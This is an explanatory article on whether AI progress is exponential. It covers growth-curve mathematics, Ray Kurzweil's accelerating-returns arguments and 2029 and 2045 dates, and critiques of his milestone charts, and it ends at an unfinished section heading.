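# Is AI progress exponential? The measurements, and the case against Kurzweil's projections

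## What does it mean to say that AI research progresses exponentially?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build computer systems that can do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Many observers describe its progress as exponential. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who argues that technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. Based on this "law of accelerating returns", he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, when change becomes so rapid that it permanently transforms human life. Critics dispute both the charts used to support the law and the inference that faster computers will lead to more intelligent ones.

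Whether AI progress is exponential is a separate question from whether Kurzweil's reasons for saying so are sound, though people often treat them as one. If companies spent five times as much on AI every year, some measures of AI would grow exponentially for as long as the money lasted, and the spending would explain the growth without any law of evolution. Likewise, a flaw in one of Kurzweil's historical charts has no bearing on how fast this year's systems are improving.

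### The growth curves

In everyday speech "exponential" often means little more than "fast". The mathematical sense is narrower, and it is easiest to see next to linear growth, which adds the same amount in every period. A quantity x that starts at x₀ and gains an amount a per period reaches, after t periods,

x(t) = x₀ + at

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the amount it adds rises with the quantity itself:

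x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt)

Here e is the constant 2.718… and k is the growth rate. The quantity doubles in a time of ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k, however large it already is. This fixed doubling time defines exponential growth, and it can be long. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gives the example of a bank account. At 1% interest a year, the balance takes about 70 years to double, but its growth is exponential, like that of a computer chip whose speed doubles every 18 months. Over a short period, the growth looks like a straight line. After five years, $100 becomes $105.10, compared with $105 if the account earned a flat one dollar a year. After 70 years, the two sums are about $201 and $170.

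Growth can also speed up without being exponential. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts the main cases into one equation, in which the rate of growth depends on the present size of the quantity raised to some power r:

rate of growth = k · x^r

With r = 0, the rate of growth doesn't depend on size, so growth is linear. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = ½, growth is quadratic, so the curve keeps getting steeper but the percentage gain shrinks each period. A steepening curve is therefore not enough to show that growth is exponential.

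When r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. For r = 2 the formula is

x(t) = C / (T − t)

where T is that date and C sets the scale. Take C and T both equal to 10. The quantity starts at 1, doubles after 5 periods, doubles again after another 2.5, then after 1.25, and so on. The doubling times add up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the tenth period ends. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense of the word.

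Felten sees no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to behave like this, and adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. That second claim is too strong. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports that several researchers found that a hyperbola fit the growth of world population well until about 1970, when population stopped following the curve. Ord would expect roughly this of any hyperbola, since a model can describe a long stretch of growth well and still fail before the date at which it reaches infinity.

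A quantity can also grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, as it would under hyperbolic growth. Ord shows that this happens when the rate of growth is x · log x. The doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a series that, unlike 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, has no finite sum. Calling AI progress "superexponential", meaning that its doubling time is shrinking, therefore does not imply that it will reach infinity at a finite date.

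The remaining curve is the one that critics of Kurzweil most often have in mind. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling L:

x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

A logistic curve grows at a rate of k · x · (1 − x/L), where L is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. That term shrinks as x rises. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where x is half of L, and growth then slows towards zero.

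Growth that uses up physical resources must end in some such way. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain room only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. The case is less clear for knowledge, though if the universe holds a finite stock of useful facts, the last ones may be slow to find and knowledge too would level off. Few people on either side of the argument about AI would insist that growth can continue forever. They disagree about how high the limit is and how soon it will start to matter.

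### Reading a logarithmic chart

Most charts of computing and AI use a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 30. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, and the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000. An exponential climbs one such step in every doubling time, which makes it a straight line. The algebra is short: taking the logarithm of both sides of the exponential formula gives

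ln x(t) = ln x₀ + kt

and this is the formula for linear growth, with k as the slope. Linear and logistic growth bend downwards on the same axis, and hyperbolic growth bends upwards.

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, drew the most famous chart of this kind in 1965. It plotted the number of components on a computer chip using only a handful of points, and Moore expected the line to continue for at least ten years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) plots the later figures, which stay close to a straight line for more than half a century, doubling about every two years.

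The drawback of a logarithmic axis is that it makes large differences near the top of the chart look small. If the axis runs from one to a million, a quantity at half its expected value sits only a twentieth of the chart's height below the trend line.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and grow at the same rate early on. The first keeps doubling every period, while the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and one million.

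| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five periods the exponential and the lower logistic differ by 3%. After seven they differ by 11%, so a measurement error of 10% would have hidden the difference until about then. By the tenth period the exponential is twice the lower logistic, which has already passed its inflection point. The ceiling in the last column is a thousand times higher, but this delays the inflection point by only ten periods, and no one could detect that ceiling from the numbers at period ten.

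Fitting an S-curve to the early points does not solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) calls the result "spurious certainty", because the fit produces a ceiling even when the data contain no information about one. In its example, the first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts. If they behave differently from everyone else, their purchases cannot be used to predict how many people will eventually buy it.

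Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that they flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It advises forecasters to prefer the result with the highest ceiling. Early data therefore give poor support both to a confident exponential forecast and to a critic's claim, based on an S-curve fitted to the same points, that growth will soon end. Over a short enough window, even a straight line is hard to rule out, as in the bank account example. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes that in models of population growth, exponential growth is at first approximately linear.

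### Four things that "AI progress" can mean

A growth curve tracks a particular quantity, and AI has several to choose from. Describing them requires three terms. A model is a program that has learned patterns from data and uses them to produce text, images or other output. Training produces a model by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it makes fewer mistakes on examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

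"AI progress" may refer to inputs, meaning the money, chips and researchers that go into the work. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The input with the longest good record is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, statistics that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

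It may refer to efficiency, which means getting the same result from less. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks how much less computation a model needs to reach the same capability as algorithms, data and training techniques improve. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. Prices are a rougher measure of efficiency, because they also reflect cheaper chips and the seller's profit. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold every year.

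A third meaning is measured capability, or how well models do on tests. The fourth is AI's effect outside the laboratory, including on scientific discoveries, output per worker and jobs.

The claim that AI is growing exponentially can be true of one of these quantities and false of another. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem in written steps before they answer) appeared. At these rates, the compute behind a leading model would multiply by 5 each year, going from 1 unit to 125 in three years, while a score that began at 100 would rise to 142.

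Altman's essay *Three Observations* offers a formula that would produce this pattern, in which a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every fivefold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and exponential growth in resources yields linear growth in intelligence. The Epoch figures fit this formula but do not confirm it, because algorithms improved during the same years. Nobody has also shown that 14 points near the top of the index represent the same gain in ability as 14 points lower down.

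Sceptics have used the same relation. In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, a short essay of January 2023, the computer scientist Victor Lagerkvist objected that language models improve logarithmically, because a modest gain takes vastly more training data. This is a good reply to anyone who infers exponential capability from exponential inputs. But Lagerkvist measures progress against data, so his objection does not settle how capability grows over time, which is what the usual claim is about. If returns to data are logarithmic, capability would stagnate with a fixed supply of data but grow linearly if the supply doubled every year. Better algorithms would add to progress in either case.

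Something similar may hold for science as a whole. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the cumulative number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of total investment. If budgets rise exponentially, first-rate findings then arrive at a constant rate. Second-rate findings may grow as fast as investment, so whether "research" is growing exponentially depends partly on which findings we count.

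Effects are the hardest of the four to fit to a curve. In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and argues that investment should therefore keep growing exponentially. He gives no data for the claim and runs a company that depends on such investment, so it is best read as a conjecture.

Steady progress can also have sudden effects in a simpler way. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level, and the whole range of human intelligence occupies a narrow band far above that starting point. For a long time people notice almost no progress, because they are poor at distinguishing levels of less-than-human performance. The line then crosses the human band quickly, which looks like an explosion to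 observers even though the machines have improved at the same rate throughout.

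## What did Kurzweil claim, and how did he reach his dates?

Kurzweil began forecasting to time his own inventions. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) writes that he realised in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time, even when the engineers get them to work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and other components improved, so that he could design for the parts that would exist when he finished. By the 1990s, he had developed these models into a theory of technology as a whole.

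The 2029 date is older than that book. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls first predicting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people. The machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which.

### Why each advance should speed up the next

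In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil presents his law as a fact about evolution in general, with technology as its latest stage. Each stage produces more capable methods that help create the next, which therefore takes less time. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and Homo sapiens hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel then took people tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Critics object to how he chose these events, but the mechanism is easy to see in computing, where engineers use existing computers to design better ones.

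Kurzweil argues that exponential growth in computing continues because a new method takes over when engineers exhaust the old one. The standard objection is that exponential growth uses up the resources it depends on, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this for any particular technology, which follows an S-curve and levels off. But he points out that computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors, and then integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these five. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to follow.

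He also argues that the series as a whole shouldn't run out as the rabbits do, because innovation depends on better tools, which each stage supplies, and on new variation, which comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he thinks this limit won't begin to constrain growth for a couple of centuries.

A chain of S-curves need not add up to an exponential, however. Suppose each technology improves computing a thousandfold before it stalls, and a new one arrives every 20 years. Computing power then doubles about every two years in the long run. If the gaps lengthen to 30, 40 and 50 years, the technologies still form a chain of S-curves, but long-run growth slows with each replacement. If the gaps shorten, growth is faster than exponential. The argument therefore depends on the feedback between generations to keep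 the replacements coming on time, and only the historical record can show whether it does.

Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 computing machines from across the twentieth century, measured as instructions per second per 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic axis, so he concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

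### The equations behind the law

Kurzweil supports the law with a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to V:

V = c₁ · W

rate of growth of W = c₂ · V

Substituting the first line into the second shows that W grows at a rate of c₁c₂ · W. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, and computing power grows with it. He considers the first assumption conservative, because a better circuit and a better processor design multiply each other's effects, while his model treats the gains as additive.

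The second assumption matters more. In Ord's equation, where growth is proportional to x^r, feedback produces an exponential only if r is exactly 1, and Kurzweil's model assumes that it is. If a given amount of computing power yielded less new knowledge as the easier discoveries ran out, r would be below 1, and the curve would steepen without being exponential.

To get the second layer of growth, Kurzweil adds money. As computing becomes more useful, people spend more on it, and he lets this spending, N, grow exponentially at a rate n:

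rate of growth of W = c · e^(nt) · W

The logarithm of W now grows exponentially, so W grows double exponentially. (The exponent in Kurzweil's printed solution rises only with the square of time, which is slower, but his equations do imply the result he wanted.) As in Ord's x · log x case, the doubling time keeps shrinking but W stays finite.

In this model, the acceleration comes entirely from increased spending on computers. If spending stays level, growth falls back to a plain exponential. Spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever, so this source of acceleration is limited, whether or not new kinds of circuit are developed.

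### When 1,000 dollars buys a brain

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed a target. He put the human brain at 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He then fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data. For calculations per second per 1,000 dollars, the formula is

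log₁₀(calculations) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 14 months in 2000. Setting it equal to the capacity of one brain, or of ten billion brains, reproduces the dates in Kurzweil's essay.

| Milestone | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | Doubling time the formula implies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 11 months |
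| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10²¹ | 2037 | 9 months |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 | 8 months |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10³¹ | 2059 | 7 months |

The brain estimate is rough, and nobody has shown that a connection between neurons does the equivalent of 200 calculations a second. Kurzweil himself mentions speculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that an efficient simulation would need about 1,000 times less computing. But he argues that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years, and by his formula this is nearly right. A brain that required 1,000 times more computing would push the first milestone from 2023 to 2032. The argument is good as long as the growth lasts, but it means the forecast depends much more on the speed of that growth than on the neuroscience.

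### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil distinguishes fast computers from intelligent ones, though critics often accuse him of confusing the two. In the 2001 essay, he calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and treats software as the more important problem.

Kurzweil's preferred approach was to copy the design of the brain. Researchers could already slice and scan a frozen brain, though far too slowly, and the resolution of scanners for living brains was improving every year. He expected that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, record every relevant connection from close up, and transmit the data by radio. Engineers would then work out how each brain region works and run the same methods on circuits millions of times faster than neurons.

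Kurzweil argues that the brain can be reverse-engineered because its design must be far simpler than a finished brain. He estimates that a finished brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes, while the genome that specifies its design contains only about a billion, or about a hundred million once the repetition is removed. The rest comes from learning. As evidence that researchers could reverse-engineer the brain region by region, he cites Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds. The model is a fair example of the method, but hearing is very different from reasoning, and one working region can't show how long the others would take.

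Kurzweil's date of 2029 fits this schedule, in which hardware becomes cheap enough in the early 2020s and brain scanning is complete by about the end of the decade. The price curve alone would have put human-level AI in 2023. The six extra years reflect his judgement about software, for which he had no comparable series of measurements.

In 2001 he also mentioned another route, which is closer to what happened. He said engineers might train large neural networks, programs loosely modelled on networks of neurons, until computers could read and learn from the world's written material.

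### From 2029 to 2045

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that growth stays finite in his singularity, unlike in a mathematical one. It only looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds. In the *Epilogue*, he gives a ceiling of about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for the whole universe.

The date comes from another calculation about hardware. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group that studies AI forecasts reconstructs it from the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of 1,000 dollars each, so the world adds

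10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

in a single year. This equals his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s a single purchase of 1,000 dollars buys 10²⁶. At the same level of spending, the computers bought in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The date 2045 doesn't follow from this arithmetic. Computers match humanity's total capacity more than a decade earlier, and how many times that capacity it would take to transform human life irreversibly is a matter of opinion. The calculation also leaves out self-improvement by intelligent machines, the process Kurzweil describes most vividly. In the 2001 essay he imagines scientists who think a million times faster than people and make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone would account for the century, provided that experiments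 and factories kept pace. If machines began improving themselves this way soon after 2029, it's hard to see why the singularity would require another 16 years of falling computing prices.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is for progress in general. He claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, or about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century, because the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade.

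Take the rate in 2000 as one year of progress per calendar year. After t years it is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is the area under this curve:

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Reaching Kurzweil's number requires crediting each decade with the rate it attains only at its end. The first decade then counts as 10 × 2 years, the second as 10 × 4, and the tenth as 10 × 1,024, for a total of about 20,500 years. Other figures of his fit the same method, including 10,000 years of change in the next 90, which appears in Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of a talk he gave.

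| Period | Kurzweil's figure, in years of progress | Each decade at its closing rate | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 20 (25 in the 2001 essay) | 20 | 14 |
| Next 25 years | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Next 90 years | 10,000 | 10,220 | 7,370 |
| Next 100 years | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,760 |

The closing-rate method overstates the totals by up to half, but it inflates both centuries about equally, so the ratio between them is still roughly a thousand. The doubling time matters far more. The twenty-first century would bring about 2,200 years of progress if the rate of progress doubled every 15 years, but about 900 if it doubled every 20 years.

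A more basic difficulty is that Kurzweil doesn't make clear what "a year of progress" measures. It can't be computing price-performance, since by his own formula that rises by a factor of about 10⁴⁹ over the century. He ties the rate of progress to paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes of approach, such as fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. He gives no rule for deciding what counts as one shift, or whether all shifts count equally. If a shift took four years in 2000, which is one reading of his "few years", there would be about 250 shifts a year by 2100. It is hard to say what observation would confirm or refute this.

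Kurzweil corrected other people's forecasts by converting years of progress at the current rate into calendar years. When a Nobel laureate told a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take a century of progress at the current rate, but concluded that it would take 25 calendar years because he expected progress to accelerate. If the rate of progress grows continuously, the same reasoning gives 30 years.

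### What he kept and what he changed

Kurzweil repeats both dates unchanged in the 2024 book and points out that other people's forecasts have moved closer to his. In a 2018 survey, AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his 2029, and it later dipped as low as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". This agreement is some evidence that 2029 was a reasonable date, but it doesn't support his reasoning, which most of the forecasters had not used.

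Kurzweil's reasoning changed between 2001 and 2024. In 2001, his law of accelerating returns covered every evolutionary process, and price-performance curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. His 2024 book states the law for information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper, and the chart now starts in 1939 and shows a roughly straight line. He gives a doubling time of about 16 months, whereas the 2001 formula implied less than 11 months by then. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. This growth is very fast, but it is exponential, whereas he had calculated his dates from a double exponential.

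Kurzweil used to expect the software to come mainly from brain scanning, but he now credits AI's progress to neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples. He notes that these networks can solve problems their designers don't understand. Researchers had the idea by the 1960s, but he argues that it became practical only with cheap computing and large amounts of data. The change helps his case because it ties AI more closely to the price of computing and no longer requires anyone to work out how the brain functions first.

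According to a summary in the legal publication JD Supra, he wrote in the same book that AI still lacked common sense, a feel for social nuance, and a long enough memory for context, and he expected it to have all three by 2029. He has also broadened the 2029 prediction. He told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted both a passed Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer that can do anything a person can do.

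Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but now describes it more modestly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes his earlier claim that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In his 2024 book, he speaks of millions. He may not be measuring the same thing in both cases. If he is, the two figures differ by a factor of up to a thousand, or about 13 years of growth at one doubling every 16 months.

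The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* that Kurzweil told a conference in San Francisco in April 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2029 at the latest. He expected brains and AI to merge in the early 2030s, so closely that people would struggle to tell where a thought came from. He also said that from 2032, medicine would add a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. In an interview ten years earlier, he had put that milestone at 2029. He plans to publish his next book in 2029 and announce in it that AGI is here.

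In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a set of statements from that November, Kurzweil describes AI as a way for people to expand who they are. He says this "will expand exponentially" and will let them consider things that were impossible even a year before. He is applying "exponentially" to human thought, but he offers no measurement of it.

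## Do Kurzweil's historical charts support his law?

Some of Kurzweil's charts plot quantities that anyone can check, such as how many calculations 1,000 dollars bought in a given year. His broadest chart instead plots milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, which arrive at ever shorter intervals. This chart has the most serious flaw, but without it the law of accelerating returns would rest on evidence about computers and a few related technologies, and his claim about evolution in general would have little support.

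### How to get a straight line out of history

Kurzweil calls this chart *Countdown to Singularity*. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line that runs from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades, and Kurzweil concludes that evolution has accelerated all along, first in biology and then in technology.

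The same line appears if people simply remember the distant past in less detail. Suppose a historian lists one event from about 10 billion years ago, one from 1 billion, one from 100 million, and so on down to ten years ago. The first gap is 9 billion years, or nine tenths of the first event's age. The next is 900 million years, again nine tenths of the event's age, and the same holds all the way down the list. More generally, if each event is q times as old as the one after it, then

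gap = (1 − 1/q) × age

and taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/q)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. The value of q only moves the line up or down, and the calculation doesn't use the true pace of change.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post, derived this result soon after Kurzweil's book came out. It argues that anyone fitting both the early universe and the Internet on one timeline will tend to space events evenly by powers of ten. A person living in 1600 could have named as many momentous events from the previous century as we can from ours, but we now group most of them under "the Reformation".

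Real lists follow the pattern closely. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled the milestone data behind several of Kurzweil's charts. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) groups 302 events from many lists into 28 "canonical" milestones and dates them in years before 2000. Some of these milestones appear below, with the gaps between them calculated from his dates.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
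|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Asteroid collision, first primates | 55 million | 26.5 million | 48% |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, electricity, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |

All but the last of the 27 gaps in the full list lie between 35% and 75% of the event's age, with no clear trend over 15 billion years. This pattern is more likely to come from similar habits among the people who compiled the lists than from a single law of acceleration that applies to the formation of galaxies, the evolution of apes and the growth of European industry.

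The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern and had the same doubt about it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he notes that the gaps between great steps in computing seemed to roughly halve each time, from the mechanical calculator in 1623 to Babbage's programmable machine in the 1830s, the theory of computation in the 1930s, and the World Wide Web in 1990. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to nothing between 2030 and 2040. But he also asks whether this impression is a by-product of memory. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggests as a general rule that people give equal space in memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past.

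A milestone chart would look the same whether history's acceleration was enormous, modest or absent, so it can't serve as evidence for Kurzweil's law. History may still have accelerated, and hardly anyone would deny that daily life changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age.

### A singularity in every century

The straight line also doesn't describe exponential growth. If the gap between events is a fixed share of their age, then the number of events per year is a constant divided by the number of years before the present. That is the hyperbolic formula C / (T − t), where T is the year someone drew the chart. With exponential growth, the line on these axes would flatten toward the present, because the gap between events would settle near its current value.

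Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tested this on Modis's milestones. He converted each gap into a rate and found that the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029 fits Kurzweil's data almost perfectly, and Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential even though his chart shows a hyperbola. The match with Kurzweil's own 2029 date is a coincidence, since Kurzweil derived that date from hardware and brain scanning. Korotayev thinks the hyperbolic pattern is real, partly because a list compiled independently by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow, and he doesn't expect change to become infinite.

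But under the formula, each gap is also about 49% of the time remaining until 2029, which is the memory pattern with the end point moved three decades later. Panov used different sources from Modis, but he too was looking back from about the year 2000. To tell real acceleration from an effect of perspective, we would need lists written in other centuries. Events in a list from 1600 should still be well spaced in 1600 if the hyperbola is real, but crowd together just before 1600 if it comes from memory.

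In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. Drum extended the line to the previous month, by which time major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally that someone who drew the same chart in 1800, or when the first cities appeared, would also have concluded that the singularity was happening right then.

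In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't reach into the future. He said he would extend a straight line only on a chart with a linear time axis. He had offered the milestone chart just to show that acceleration had occurred in the past. This is a fair answer to Drum, and Kelly's essay also confuses exponentials with hyperbolas. But Kurzweil's reply doesn't address the main objection, which is that the chart can't show past acceleration.

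Even where the acceleration is real, population growth may have caused it. An earlier proposal by the same writer as the *Special Present* post put the rate at two breakthroughs per century per billion people. At that rate, a world of one billion people would produce two breakthroughs in a century and a world of six billion would produce twelve, even if nobody became more inventive and no invention helped to produce the next. Population stopped growing hyperbolically around 1970, so this explanation predicts a slowdown, while Kurzweil's law does not.

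### Who chose the points?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, suspected Kurzweil of picking milestones that fit the curve. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, shows how easily this can be done. Space exploration appears to be winding down if the milestones run from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. Listing the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement and gay rights makes moral progress seem headed for a singularity in about 1969, which didn't come.

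The biologist PZ Myers made a related complaint about the early part of the chart, which counts mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes his observation that the lineage leading to cows has similar divisions, so for billions of years cows were on the same course to the singularity as we were. Modis's list of 28 milestones has the same bias. It includes the first orangutan, and his method treats all the milestones as roughly equal in importance, so the orangutan counts about as much as the Industrial Revolution.

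Kurzweil would presumably answer Myers that the chart follows the one line of descent that led to technology, which is how he describes it in his reply to Kelly. But we know which line that was only because we are at the end of it. Biologists also divide our ancestry more finely as it gets closer to us, which shortens the gaps on the chart whether or not evolution sped up.

Accused of picking points, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he had repeated the exercise with fourteen lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Most of the people who compiled them had no interest in acceleration, yet their lists still produced a straight line. This is a good reply to Lanier, at least on whether Kurzweil himself chose points to fit his law.

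Kurzweil's reply that he used fifteen independent sources is weaker than it sounds, because Modis, who had collected the lists, disowned the data in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One list was Modis's own guesswork, another had arrived without dates, which he filled in himself, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil also counted the average of thirteen of the lists as a separate source. Better lists wouldn't have removed the bias toward recent events, since all the compilers looked back from the late twentieth century.

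### The same milestones as an S-curve

Modis had reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, then

change = constant / gap

so shorter gaps mean larger changes. He plotted this quantity against the milestone's number in the sequence and fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped rate of growth that belongs to a logistic curve. The two fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ enormously.

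| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |

The exponential fit predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written two decades after the original study, Modis reports that none of the first three milestones that fit predicted had appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, fourteen years later than the exponential fit predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic fit predicted. He now expects another around 2050 to 2052, with change slowing from here on.

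These forecasts count against extending the milestone curve as an exponential, which Kurzweil's defenders sometimes do even if he doesn't. But they are poor support for Modis's S-curve, because Modis decides which events qualify as milestones, and someone else might have counted the smartphone or the revival of neural networks around 2012. His measure of change is also the inverse of the gap between milestones, so any bias in memory also distorts the measure.

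In 2012 Modis wondered whether the crowding of recent milestones was "simply a matter of perception", after someone told him that Facebook mattered as much as the Internet. In 2025 he answered that the greatest milestones survive the passage of time, and that his fit depends mostly on those since the Renaissance, which people are unlikely to have forgotten. That is reasonable for the printing press, but it means the fit depends mostly on about six points.

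His general rule is that every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic curve. Even if that is true, the rule doesn't tell us where the ceiling is, and his own attempts to find one show that such estimates can be badly wrong. In 2005 he judged that Internet use in the United States had already levelled off at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use it.

### Did semiconductors grow exponentially?

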